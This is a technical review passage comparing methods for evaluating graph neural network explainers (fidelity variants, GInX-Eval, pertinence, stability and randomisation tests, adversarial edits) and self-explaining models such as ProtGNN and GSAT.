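Inverse ranked first by a wide margin on MNISTbin, a dataset of handwritten zeros and ones converted to graphs, and Random ranked first on BA-2Motifs. Truth scored only about 0.5 on every dataset with a known pattern except Benzene, where the task is to detect a benzene ring.

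Amara and colleagues blame out-of-distribution graphs, but the size of the explanations probably contributed too. The expected pattern covers about 24% of the edges in MNISTbin, so Inverse keeps the other 76%, while the real explainers could keep only 10 edges. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) points out that Fid− can favour explanations with many redundant edges. The MNISTbin network also stayed accurate after its input graphs lost most of their edges, so it may not have relied on the expected pattern.

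### GInX-Eval

Amara and colleagues' remedy is to make the reduced graphs familiar to the network:

1. Train a GNN and run the explainer on every training and test graph.
2. Remove the top-ranked fraction t of the edges from each graph.
3. Fine-tune the network, which means continuing its training, on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
5. Repeat for larger values of t.

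```
GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after removing the top fraction t
```

If accuracy falls even after fine-tuning, the removed edges probably carried information about the label that the remaining edges do not. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put such edges first:

```
EdgeRank = sum over t = 0, 0.1, ..., 0.8 of (1 − t) × [ GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t) ]
```

A 0.4 drop in accuracy adds 0.4 to EdgeRank if it occurs when the first tenth of the edges is removed, but only 0.2 if it occurs between t = 0.5 and t = 0.6.

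Amara and colleagues checked the procedure on BA-HouseGrid, an artificial dataset in which each graph contains either houses or grids. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even when they removed the irrelevant edges first, as Inverse does. With fine-tuning, removing those edges did not reduce accuracy, but removing the top 10% of edges according to Truth reduced it sharply.

They then applied it to 12 explainers on six graph classification datasets. Removing random edges did more damage than removing the edges chosen by Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, PGExplainer, RCExplainer or occlusion, which scores each edge by deleting it and recording the change in output. GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer did better, about as well as Random and Truth.

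That comparison is a poor basis for calling an explainer uninformative, because the test barely separates random edges from the expected ones. Random did about as much damage as Truth on every dataset with a known pattern except Benzene. Amara and colleagues suggest that random removal hits a few important edges by chance, which can be enough to break a pattern. Many edges also seem redundant. On MUTAG, removing half of the edges at random lowered accuracy only from about 91% to 85%.

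### What fine-tuning measures

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the network GInX-Eval scores is not the one the explainer described. Suppose again that the molecules with a nitro group are exactly those with a carbon ring, and that the original network uses only the nitro group. A faithful explainer marks the nitro group. Once that group is removed from every molecule, the network can learn to use the ring instead, and its accuracy recovers. The faithful explanation then gets a GInX score near zero.

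The removals can also reveal the label. If an explainer cuts nitro groups out of the mutagenic molecules and scattered bonds out of the others, the fine-tuned network can learn to tell the two classes apart by what is missing. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, warn that this leakage makes comparisons between explainers unfair. They fine-tune the network with random masking that does not depend on any explanation, and also mask randomly when scoring. To check the method, they degraded good explainers and found that F-Fidelity recovered the correct order better than earlier scores did. All explainers are scored on the same fine-tuned network, though this network still differs from the original.

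Out-of-distribution graphs also cause problems while an explainer is learning its mask. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), which explains predicted links in knowledge graphs, therefore trains its mask against a second GNN trained to handle missing edges. This gives the mask better feedback, but the explanation fits the second GNN and may misdescribe the first, as can happen with a surrogate.

### Robust fidelity

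Zheng and colleagues' 2023 method keeps the original network and makes smaller changes to the graph. Instead of removing the whole explanatory subgraph S, it removes a random part of it. Instead of keeping S alone, it keeps S together with a random part of everything else:

```
robust Fid+ = average of [ p(G) − p(G without a random fraction α1 of S) ]
robust Fid− = average of [ p(G) − p(S with a random fraction α2 of the other edges) ]
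```

Setting α1 = 1 and α2 = 0 gives the ordinary scores. With α1 = 0 and α2 = 1, the graph doesn't change, so both scores are zero whatever the explanation. Zheng and colleagues used α1 = 0.1, α2 = 0.9 and 50 random samples in their tests. For a graph with 60 edges and an explanation of 10, robust Fid+ then removes about one of the explanation's edges per sample, and robust Fid− removes about five of the other 50.

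To test the scores, they started from the planted pattern and spoiled it by degrees, dropping some of its edges and adding irrelevant ones. They then calculated the rank correlation between each score and the number of edits separating the spoiled explanation from the pattern. Since Fid+ should fall as the explanation gets worse, the ideal value is −1:

| Dataset | GCN, Fid+ | GCN, robust Fid+ | GIN, Fid+ | GIN, robust Fid+ |
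|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Circles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Robust Fid+ ranked the explanations almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases, whereas ordinary Fid+ did so in only one. For the GIN on Tree-Grid, both versions ranked them in exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalises poorly on this task. It may also be that the GIN does not use the planted grid, in which case the scores may be right about the network. The test cannot distinguish these possibilities because the correct explanation is defined as the cause of the label.

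Small removals also make redundant evidence harder to detect. Suppose a network's predicted probability falls by 0.60 only when a molecule has no complete nitro group left. In a molecule with one group, removing each of the group's two bonds with probability 0.1 breaks it in 19% of samples, so robust Fid+ is about 0.11. In a molecule with two groups, both break in fewer than 4% of samples, so an explanation that correctly marks both groups scores only about 0.02. Ordinary Fid+ would be 0.60 for both molecules.

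Robust fidelity doesn't solve the problem of explanation size either. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that marking the whole graph as the explanation still gets the best possible score, so they compared only explanations with the same proportion of irrelevant edges added.

### OAR

Fang and colleagues introduced another fixed-network score in 2023, called OAR (Out-Of-Distribution-resistant Adversarial Robustness). The idea is that if an explanation contains what the prediction depends on, changing the rest of the graph should not alter the prediction. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) describes three steps:

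1. Define the score as the smallest change to the rest of the graph that alters the prediction, with the explanation held fixed.
2. Replace the search for that smallest change, which is hard to compute, with random changes.
3. Give less weight to altered graphs that look unlike the original data.

The third step addresses the out-of-distribution problem, but it makes the score depend on how well the weights identify unusual graphs. Random changes may also miss a rare edit that would flip the prediction. Like Fid−, OAR tests sufficiency, so it would give a high score to an explanation that marks only one of two nitro groups.

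### Deleting an edge or silencing it

Even for one fixed network, "removing an edge" can mean two operations. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes between deleting an edge and keeping it but setting its message to zero. Suppose a node averages messages of 6, 3 and 3, which gives 4. Deleting the edge that carries the 6 changes the average to 3, while setting its message to zero changes the average to 2 because the node still averages three messages.

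If the node adds its messages instead, both operations give 6. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations are always equivalent for a GIN with sum aggregation. The operations can differ for a GCN, whose weights depend on the number of neighbours, and for attention networks, where the attention weights of the remaining edges change.

One study ran two versions of integrated gradients, one that gradually removes edges before the network calculates its message weights and one that silences messages afterwards. It then scored both edge rankings by deletion and by silencing. In 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and architecture (GCN or an attention network), how the two rankings compared depended on which operation was used to score them. In nine of those 10, each ranking scored higher on the operation used to build it.

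GNNExplainer is also affected, because the usual software for it, PyTorch Geometric, silences messages, while many tests delete edges. Di Mauro and colleagues found that the same GNNExplainer ranking scored differently under the two operations in seven of the 11 combinations. They don't consider either operation the correct one and recommend reporting which one a test uses.

### GraphFramEx's combined score

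An explainer can also do well on Fid− and badly on Fid+, or the reverse. *GraphFramEx* combines the two in a "characterization score", a weighted harmonic mean:

```
characterization = (w₊ + w₋) / [ w₊ / Fid+  +  w₋ / (1 − Fid−) ]
```

With equal weights, a Fid+ of 0.60 and a Fid− of 0.05 give a combined score of 0.74. Like the similar score in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, the combined score is low whenever Fid+ or 1 − Fid− is low. The formula doesn't correct for out-of-distribution graphs, so any distortion they cause in Fid+ or Fid− also affects the combined score.

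*GraphFramEx* calculates fidelity against either the network's prediction or the true label, depending on whether the user wants to explain the model or the phenomenon. The two versions differ only where the network is wrong. Saliency was the only method that explained wrong predictions well.

Saliency also had the highest overall characterization score on ten real node classification datasets, with explanations of 10 edges. Most explainers found sufficient explanations, but only saliency, occlusion and a simple ranking by distance from the target node reached a Fid+ above 0.6 in any setting. But on a graph of eBay transactions with 289,000 nodes, GNNExplainer was by far the best at explaining correctly detected fraud. *GraphFramEx* attributes this to GNNExplainer's separate masks for edges and features. The saliency and integrated gradients implementations derived their edge scores from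 the node features.

### Comparing rankings with random orderings

Nerini and colleagues compare each explainer's ranking with random rankings of the same graph. Their study covers eight explainers and about two million explanations on ten tasks, one about nodes and one about edges for each of five datasets. The networks are two-layer GCNs and GATs.

Their faithfulness score, pertinence, works as follows for edges:

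1. Delete edges in the explainer's order until the prediction changes, up to a limit of 100, and record the output after each deletion.
2. Delete the same number of edges in a random order and record the outputs again.
3. Calculate the fraction of steps at which the explainer's order gives a strictly lower output.
4. Repeat with more random orders and take the average.

Suppose the probability of the predicted class after one, two and three deletions is 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 in the explainer's order, and 0.85, 0.60 and 0.55 in a random order. The probability is lower in the explainer's order at two of the three steps and equal at the other, so the explainer scores 0.67. For features, the test replaces values with those of a typical node or edge from another class instead of deleting anything.

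This design reduces the out-of-distribution problem, since both graphs at each step have lost the same number of edges. It doesn't remove it, because one order may break a graph into pieces sooner than the other. These are some of the results:

| Explainer | Features, node classification | Edges, node classification | Edges, edge classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
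| Input × gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| LRP | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

The random baseline is 0.5, so GNNExplainer's edge rankings were barely better than chance, although its feature rankings were among the best. Nerini and colleagues caution that a score below 0.5 does not necessarily mean an explainer is worse than random, because ties count as losses. If 14% of the steps are ties, an uninformative ranking will score about 0.43, the same as GraphMask on node classification. For such a ranking to match GraphMask's 0.31 on edge classification, 38% of the steps would have to be ties. In their guidelines, they still tell users to reject explanations that score below 0.5.

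They attribute the success of gradient methods to direct access to the network's weights and say that GNNExplainer and GraphMask have to rely on random perturbations. This can't be the full explanation, because GNNExplainer and GraphMask also adjust their masks using gradients that pass through the network, and Saliency, which is a plain gradient, scored only 0.68 on edges.

GNNExplainer's objective may explain part of the gap, because it rewards only sufficiency, while pertinence is high when removing the top-ranked items quickly lowers the output. In a molecule with two nitro groups, GNNExplainer may rank one group first, and deleting that group doesn't change the output. But GNNExplainer's feature mask has the same objective and scored 0.90, so other causes must contribute.

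Nerini and colleagues tested only open-source explainers that can score both node features and edges on every type of task, so their results do not cover PGExplainer, SubgraphX, GNN-LRP and some other methods. The team's own software is proprietary, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

### Why the studies disagree about gradient methods

GInX-Eval ranks gradient methods near the bottom and GNNExplainer near the top, while Nerini and colleagues found almost the reverse for edges. Other results help to narrow down the reason:

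| Study | Network used for scoring | Task | Result for gradient methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara and colleagues | Fine-tuned | Graph classification | Mostly no better than random edges |
| Nerini and colleagues | Fixed | Node and edge tasks | Best |
| *GraphFramEx* | Fixed | Node classification | Saliency best on ten real datasets |
| Proszewska and colleagues | Fixed | Graph classification | Best at locating known patterns of atoms |

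The type of task is unlikely to be the main reason, because Proszewska and colleagues also studied graph classification and found that gradient methods did well. However, their test compared explanations with a known rule and scored atoms instead of edges.

The difference between features and edges doesn't resolve the conflict either. GNNExplainer's 0.90 on features would fit its good result in GInX-Eval, but GInX-Eval removes edges, and the two studies still disagree on edges. How each study turns a gradient into an edge score could matter, since a score derived from node features can miss what an edge contributes. Whether removal means deletion or silencing may also have affected the size of the gap in Nerini and colleagues' study, because the two can differ for both of their architectures.

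Retraining is the most likely reason. In Amara and colleagues' own experiments, on the same networks and datasets, gradient methods and occlusion generally ranked above GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer when the network stayed fixed, and below them after fine-tuning. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the fixed-network test kept only the explanation, which measures sufficiency, while the fine-tuning test removed it, which measures necessity.

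*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) offers weaker evidence in the same direction, from language models. It found that gradient explanations looked more faithful when tested on a model trained to handle missing words than they had in an earlier test that relied on retraining. The suspected reasons were that the earlier test leaked the label and that the new training made the model more robust. But input times gradient, one of the two best methods in Nerini and colleagues' study, appeared to be the worst in the language-model study, so rankings may not carry over between types of model.

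The fixed-network results are more relevant to a user who wants to know what a particular trained network relied on. GInX-Eval is better for testing whether the marked edges contain information that a network needs to learn the label. Scoring one set of explanations by deletion on the same graphs, before and after fine-tuning, would show how much of the disagreement comes from retraining.

### The Explanation-Generalization Score

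Another test trains new networks instead of fine-tuning the old one. In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) reason that the true cause of a label should stay predictive when other properties of the data change. If an explainer has found that cause, a network trained to focus on it should do better on unfamiliar data, such as molecules heavier than those in the training set.

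Their procedure is:

1. Train an ordinary GNN and run the explainer on it.
2. Keep the top 30% of nodes in each graph and find the connected fragment that occurs most often among them.
3. Mark every occurrence of that fragment in the positive graphs as important.
4. Train a new GNN with a penalty on its gradients for the unmarked nodes.
5. Compare its accuracy with that of the ordinary GNN on data with a different distribution.

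```
EGS = 100% × (accuracy of guided GNN − accuracy of ordinary GNN) / accuracy of ordinary GNN
```

If guidance raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84, the Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is 5%. Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models. Their four datasets gave 280 combinations of data split and cross-validation fold. For each combination, they trained ten versions of each of four architectures: one without guidance, one guided by the known pattern, and eight guided by explainers.

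Guiding a GAT with the known pattern gave positive scores in all the main results, from 0.01% to 10.58%. On MUTAG, most explainers also helped, but less than the known pattern did. On a dataset where the label depends on triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero. The most common fragment had shrunk to a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere, so the procedure marked every node as important and the penalty had no effect. These zeros reflect the conversion into fragments more than the quality of the original explanations.

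The reported scores are also biased upward, because Zhang and colleagues test each guided network on several shifted datasets and report the highest EGS. If guidance changes accuracy by −3%, −2% and +1% on three datasets, the reported score is +1%.

EGS measures whether an explanation describes the world, so it can penalise one that describes the model correctly. If the ordinary network relies on chlorine because chlorine happens to be common among the mutagenic molecules in its training data, a faithful explainer marks the chlorine. The new network then learns to focus on chlorine, its accuracy falls on molecules where chlorine doesn't predict mutagenicity, and the explainer gets a negative EGS. Input times gradient had negative scores on two of the four MUTAG splits by molecular weight, which is compatible with its high pertinence in Nerini and colleagues' study.

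## Tests of stability under reruns, small edits and randomised weights

Researchers can also test an explainer by comparing its explanations with one another. They can run it twice on the same graph, before and after a small edit to the graph that does not change the prediction, or on both the trained network and a copy with random weights. The first two comparisons measure stability, and the third checks whether the explanation depends on anything the network learned.

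### Running the explainer twice

GNNExplainer starts from random mask values, so two runs on the same network can return different explanations. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, using a GNN that classifies sentences as positive or negative. One sentence, labelled positive, is about a film that won't win any Academy Awards but will win some hearts. GNNExplainer marked "definitely win some hearts" in one run and "win academy awards" in another. Without its negation, the second phrase also sounds like praise, so either phrase could plausibly get a positive prediction on its own.

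Kosan, Verma and colleagues measured this variation in *GNNX-BENCH* (2023). They ran each explainer with three random seeds on the same trained GCN, kept the top 10 edges each time, and calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges in both explanations divided by the number in at least one. Two explanations that share 5 of their 10 edges have a similarity of 5/15, or 0.33. The table shows the average over the three pairs of seeds. For comparison, the second column gives the estimated similarity of two random sets of 10 edges from a graph of average size.

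| Dataset | Random edges | GNNExplainer | CF² | PGExplainer | RCExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Proteins | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| MUTAG | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| IMDB-B | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| AIDS | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| NCI1 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

GNNExplainer was the least stable on every dataset except MUTAG. On IMDB-B, whose graphs link actors who appeared in the same film, two runs shared about 3 of their 10 edges. On AIDS they shared about 9, but the molecules have only 16 bonds on average, so two random sets of 10 would share about 6.

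Although GNNExplainer's edges changed between runs, the share of explanations that preserved the network's prediction stayed about the same. Kosan and colleagues conclude that several explanations of similar quality exist. A better optimiser would not remove this kind of instability. In the earlier molecule with two nitro groups, either group scores well on GNNExplainer's objective, and repeated runs may show both. Fixing the random seed would make the result repeatable but leave out one of the groups.

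Comparisons of explanations between networks need reruns on the same network as a control. Kosan and colleagues also compared explanations of the GCN with those of other architectures, and attribute the low similarity to differences in how the networks combine messages. For GNNExplainer, random starts could account for nearly all of the low similarity, since on IMDB-B it scored 0.17 between a GCN and a GAT and 0.18 between two runs on the same GCN. For RCExplainer on Proteins, the change of network clearly mattered, because similarity fell from 0.88 between reruns to 0.37 between networks.

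Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) did not include such a control in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*. They trained GCNs, GATs and GINs to distinguish two kinds of random graph. Erdős–Rényi graphs link random pairs of nodes, while Barabási–Albert graphs grow by attaching new nodes to well-connected ones, which produces a few hubs. Each node had four features: its degree (number of neighbours), its neighbours' average degree, its clustering coefficient (the share of its neighbours that are linked to each other) and its core number (a measure of how densely connected its surroundings are).

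In experiments by Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, GNNExplainer's feature scores changed with the GNN's architecture, number of layers, node vector size and random seed, even though every GNN reached 100% accuracy. The same happened with rewired versions of four real networks, including US air routes. Because changing the seed also changed the GNN's starting weights, they acknowledge that either the GNN or GNNExplainer may have converged to a different solution, so the experiment doesn't measure GNNExplainer's own instability.

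They also expected degree to be the most important feature, because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in how degree is distributed. GNNExplainer often scored the neighbours' average degree and the core number as high as degree or higher. This is weak evidence against GNNExplainer. Nodes in both kinds of graph have about six neighbours on average, and the networks average their node vectors over the whole graph, so the average degree cannot separate the classes. The neighbours' average degree is higher in graphs with hubs, so a network could reasonably use it to tell the classes apart, and a faithful explanation would then give it a high score.

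### Matching the network's internal vectors

Zhao and colleagues blame the inconsistency on objectives that check only the final prediction. A fragment can get the right prediction because it is out-of-distribution, or because the network finds different evidence in it than in the whole graph. Their remedy is to compare the vectors that the network computes just before its classifier. In the simplest version, the loss is:

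```
loss = usual explanation loss + λ × distance( h(G), h(S) )
```

Here h(G) is the network's vector for the whole graph, h(S) is its vector for the explanation, and λ sets the weight of the new term.

Suppose the first number in a network's vector measures evidence of a nitro group, the second measures evidence of an amino group, and the classifier adds them. A molecule with one nitro group has the vector (1, 0). Cutting off both oxygens leaves a carbon–nitrogen bond, which looks like an amino group in a graph that omits hydrogens, so this fragment has the vector (0, 1). The fragment gets the same prediction as the molecule, but their vectors are 1.41 apart. The intact nitro group's vector is at distance 0 from the molecule's, so the new term favours the intact group.

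Another version compares how far each vector lies from a set of reference vectors. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2023) adds versions based on a mixture of Gaussian distributions and on a trained estimate of mutual information. Both papers report more faithful and more consistent explanations from several explainers.

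Alignment cannot resolve every tie. If a molecule has two nitro groups in symmetrical positions, each group alone gives the same vector, and the explainer may still alternate between them. If the network adds up its node vectors, the molecule's vector reflects both groups, and the alignment term favours marking both. But the vector can also contain information that the classifier ignores, and alignment then rewards the explainer for keeping parts of the graph that don't affect the prediction.

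### Small edits to the graph

In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li and colleagues looked for small edits that change an explanation as much as possible. The edits had to preserve the model's correct prediction, keep the distribution of degrees similar and leave every edge of the original explanation in place, so the explainer could still have returned the same explanation. The edits could change at most two edges on MUTAG and ten on OGBN-Products, a large network of products that Amazon customers buy together. The table gives the average share of the original explanatory edges that the new explanation left out.

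| Explainer | MUTAG, random edits | MUTAG, targeted edits | OGBN-Products, random edits | OGBN-Products, targeted edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 34.6% | 64.8% | 21.1% | 42.2% |
| PGExplainer | 44.7% | 64.8% | 7.7% | 36.1% |
| GSAT | 26.1% | 69.9% | 11.9% | 31.9% |

GSAT has the highest figure, about 70%. It learns to explain and predict at the same time, so this fragility is not limited to post-hoc explainers.

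The effect of random edits is hard to interpret without a rerun on the unedited graph. Li and colleagues' version of MUTAG has 4,337 molecules, the same number as Kosan and colleagues' Mutagenicity dataset. On Mutagenicity, two GNNExplainer runs on the unedited graphs disagreed on about 36% of edges, roughly as much as after Li and colleagues' random edits. Li and colleagues list GNNExplainer as deterministic, so random starts may not have affected their figure, but anyone who repeats the test with random starts needs the unedited rerun as a control. The targeted edits had a much larger effect than the random ones.

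Edits designed against one explainer also changed the explanations of others. On MUTAG, saliency explanations lost up to 53.5% of their original edges, compared with 17.7% after random edits, and CAM explanations lost up to 37.5%. Saliency has no random start and no mask to optimise, and its new scores correctly describe the network's gradients on the edited graph, so the edits must have changed those gradients.

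Li and colleagues tried two defences. Screening for unusual graphs failed because the edited graphs were more than 95% similar to the originals. Hiding the explainer's objective weakened the attack, but it still did better than random edits. Existing proofs of robustness for GNNs cover a predicted label or score rather than a whole mask, and Li and colleagues left provably robust explainers to future work.

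*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* introduced GXAttack, an attack that assumes full knowledge of the network and the explainer. The experiments used artificial graphs from ShapeGGen, so the explanations could be compared with a planted pattern. On one dataset, adding or removing an average of 5.6 edges lowered the accuracy of PGExplainer's explanations from 0.641 to 0.375, while only 0.2% of the predicted labels changed. Changing 15 edges at random had almost no effect on that accuracy. In a separate run on the same dataset, the edits aimed at PGExplainer also lowered GNNExplainer's accuracy from 0.711 to 0.397 and GNN-LRP's from 0.713 to 0.394.

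The accuracy of random explanations also fell, from 0.170 to 0.096, so not all of this drop reflects a failure of the explainers. Random accuracy may have fallen because new edges enlarge the target node's neighbourhood. The test marks the top quarter of edges as the explanation, so a larger neighbourhood gives a larger explanation, which can lower the score of even a perfect ranking.

### When an explanation should change

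An edit can change the reason for a network's prediction without changing the prediction. Suppose a network predicts "mutagenic" if a molecule has a nitro group or an amino group. If an edit breaks the nitro group and creates an amino group, the prediction stays the same, but a faithful explanation has to switch from the nitro group to the amino group. An explanation that didn't change would be wrong, even though it was stable.

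Li and colleagues rule out this exact case by keeping the original explanatory edges, but the edit could still add a second reason for the classification. In one of their examples, a GNN classifies a social network user as malicious. After the user adds links to ordinary users, an explainer may attribute the classification to those links. Li and colleagues regard this as a wrong interpretation, but it would describe the GNN correctly if the GNN did use the new links as evidence.

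The results for GXAttack give some support to this reply. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* assumes that small edits that preserve the prediction are "very likely to preserve the essence" of what the model learned. But GXAttack's edits changed the probability of the predicted class by an average of 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the dataset, while random edits changed it by less than 0.01 on most datasets. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would leave the label unchanged but cut the log-odds, a common measure of the strength of evidence, roughly in half. GXAttack also had less effect on the explanations of nodes with very confident predictions, whose probabilities changed less. The paper suggests other reasons for this smaller effect, including that the explanations of these nodes were less accurate to begin with.

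Scoring the old and new explanations on the edited graph would be a more direct check. If the old edges alone still preserve the prediction and removing them still changes it, while the new edges fail both tests, the change in explanation comes from the explainer. If the new edges do better, the network's prediction probably now depends on different edges. Counting the edges that changed, as Li and colleagues do, can't distinguish these cases. Comparing explanations with a planted pattern can't either, because the pattern determines the label but may not determine how the network responds to an edited graph.

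### Replacing the learned weights

Stability is also easy to achieve without describing the network. Ranking nodes by their number of neighbours gives the same answer on every rerun and changes little after a small edit, but the ranking would be the same whichever network was being explained. Methods that do use the network can also be consistently wrong. Guided backpropagation has no random element, yet in the earlier example it gave a zero score to an input whose true gradient was +1.

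In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recalculates the explanation. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned, so an explanation that stays the same cannot be describing it. A ranking of nodes by their number of neighbours would fail this test because it does not depend on the weights.

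Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the top-down randomisation test is a poor way to rank explainers. Guided backpropagation and LRP do badly on it, but both clearly beat plain gradients, input times gradient and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred parts of images and measured the change in the network's output.

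They identify two reasons for the conflict. The first is that noisy explanations do well on the test. It compares explanations by structural similarity, an image score that depends on how two maps vary together. Two maps of random noise do not vary together, so they score close to zero, which counts as a good result.

Second, randomising the upper layers can leave much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers' output does not depend on part of an image, the network's output cannot depend on it either, whatever the upper weights are. A faithful explanation therefore gives that part a low score both before and after randomisation. Skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, also help preserve the network's behaviour. In an image network with skip connections, the class scores before and after randomising a layer remained clearly correlated.

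Explanations of a trained and a random network may also be similar because both networks pass messages along the same edges. In nitromethane, for example, an oxygen can influence the carbon only through the nitrogen, whatever the weights are, so an explainer that reports such paths may give similar results for both networks.

Other details of the test also affect its results. According to Binder and colleagues, later work found that integrated gradients failed the original version because that version discarded the signs of the scores, but passed when the signs were kept.

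### The test on a weather model

*GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) applied weight randomisation to a GNN that forecasts the weather. GNN-VIEW is an interactive tool for inspecting such models and explaining their forecasts. The model's input is the state of the atmosphere 12 and 6 hours before the target time, given as about 4.8 million numbers in 166 fields, such as temperature at a given height. The tool explains one forecast value at a time with integrated gradients or input times gradient.

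Lucatelli and colleagues randomised all the weights at once, using five seeds, and compared three kinds of pair:

- **Trained and random:** if the explanation depends on what the model learned, the similarity should be low.
- **Random and random:** this control shows how similar explanations are when neither model has learned anything.
- **Explanation and input:** a high similarity would suggest that the method mostly reproduces the input data.

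For forecasts during Hurricane Laura in 2020, explanations of the random models were always more similar to each other than to explanations of the trained model. This held for both the maps and the ranking of input fields. It also held for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and 50 with especially large errors, and the input times gradient method gave similar results.

The control answers the objection about noise, because if the explanations were pure noise, the random models' explanations would be no more similar to each other than to the trained model's. Randomising every layer also ensures that no learned lower layers remain. However, this model has a skip connection that carries the previous value of the forecast variable directly to the output, so some similarity would remain even if the explanations were faithful.

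The maps were almost uncorrelated with the input data, but the ranking of fields correlated somewhat with the size of the input values. Lucatelli and colleagues tested whether the method simply favours large inputs by replacing fields with their training averages and measuring how much the forecast changed. The integrated gradients scores predicted these changes better than the size of the inputs did. The researchers never removed the previous value of the forecast variable at the target location, because the skip connection would make any ranking that put it first look faithful.

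In the hurricane example, the model predicted temperature well, and the explanation attributed the prediction mainly to the nearby temperature six hours earlier. The model predicted rainfall poorly. The highest-ranked inputs for rainfall were temperature and geopotential (a measure related to air pressure) at higher altitudes, and earlier rainfall was not in the top ten. Lucatelli and colleagues suggest that the model may infer rain from large-scale circulation instead of from moisture and wind. They treat this as a hypothesis to test, because an explanation that depends on the learned weights can still describe them incompletely.

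## Comparison with models that produce their own explanations

A self-explaining GNN produces its explanation as part of making the prediction. Its explanations should be better than post-hoc ones if post-hoc explanations go wrong because researchers fit them to a finished network. Among self-explaining models, ProtGNN compares each graph with learned examples, GSAT learns to select edges while it learns to classify, and B-cos GNNs produce outputs that split exactly into contributions from the input nodes.

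### ProtGNN and its prototypes

ProtGNN classifies a graph by its resemblance to a few typical cases, or prototypes:

1. An ordinary GNN turns the input graph into one vector.
2. The next layer measures the distance d from this vector to each prototype, which is a vector of the same length. Each class has five prototypes.
3. A formula converts each distance into a similarity score.
4. A final linear layer combines the scores into a total for each class, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

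```
similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + 0.0001) )
```

The score falls from 9.2 at distance 0 to 4.6 at distance 0.1 and 0.7 at distance 1. Training moves each graph's vector towards a prototype of its own class and away from prototypes of other classes. It also keeps prototypes of the same class from becoming too similar.

A prototype is only a list of numbers, so training periodically replaces it with the vector of the most similar training subgraph from the same class. A tree search like SubgraphX's finds this subgraph, which the user can look at. An extended version, ProtGNN+, also shows which part of the input resembles each prototype. It uses a small network to score every edge, much as PGExplainer does, selects a subgraph from these scores, and computes similarity from that subgraph instead of the whole graph.

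*ProtGNN* describes such explanations as "always faithful to the classification decisions". This is true of the last layer, which determines the class from the similarity scores between the molecule's vector and the prototypes. But the layers before it form an ordinary GNN, and a similarity score doesn't show which atoms put the vector close to a prototype. ProtGNN+ narrows this down to a subgraph, but the network that selects the subgraph uses node vectors that contain information from outside it.

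*ProtGNN* supports its explanations with case studies. For example, the mutagenic prototypes contained nitro groups and carbon rings, as chemists would expect. The paper reports no scored comparison with a post-hoc explainer. ProtGNN was more accurate than the ordinary GNN in 12 of 15 combinations of dataset and architecture, and the differences ranged from −4.8 to +9.0 percentage points. The results are averages of only three runs, and the MUTAG test set has about 19 molecules.

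### GSAT and its noise

Miao and colleagues designed GSAT to replace the two-stage procedure they criticise. It works as follows:

1. A GNN computes a vector for every node.
2. A small network turns the vectors of each edge's endpoints into a probability p of keeping that edge.
3. During training, GSAT keeps or drops each edge at random with that probability, using a smooth approximation like PGExplainer's.
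4. The same GNN reads the thinned graph, and a separate last layer predicts the label.
5. Training adjusts all these parts together to minimise the loss:

```
loss = classification loss + β × sum over edges of [ p·log(p/r) + (1 − p)·log( (1 − p)/(1 − r) ) ]
```

The second term is zero when p equals r, which Miao and colleagues usually set to 0.7. Always keeping an edge adds 0.36 to the sum, and always dropping it adds 1.20. The term rewards randomness in which edges are kept, whereas GNNExplainer's size penalty rewards small subgraphs. An edge that makes no difference to the prediction is therefore dropped about 30% of the time. If losing an edge harms the prediction, the model can lower its total loss by raising p towards 1. The edges with the highest p form the explanation, but the others still reach the classifier about 70% of the time in training, so the prediction can depend on them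 too.

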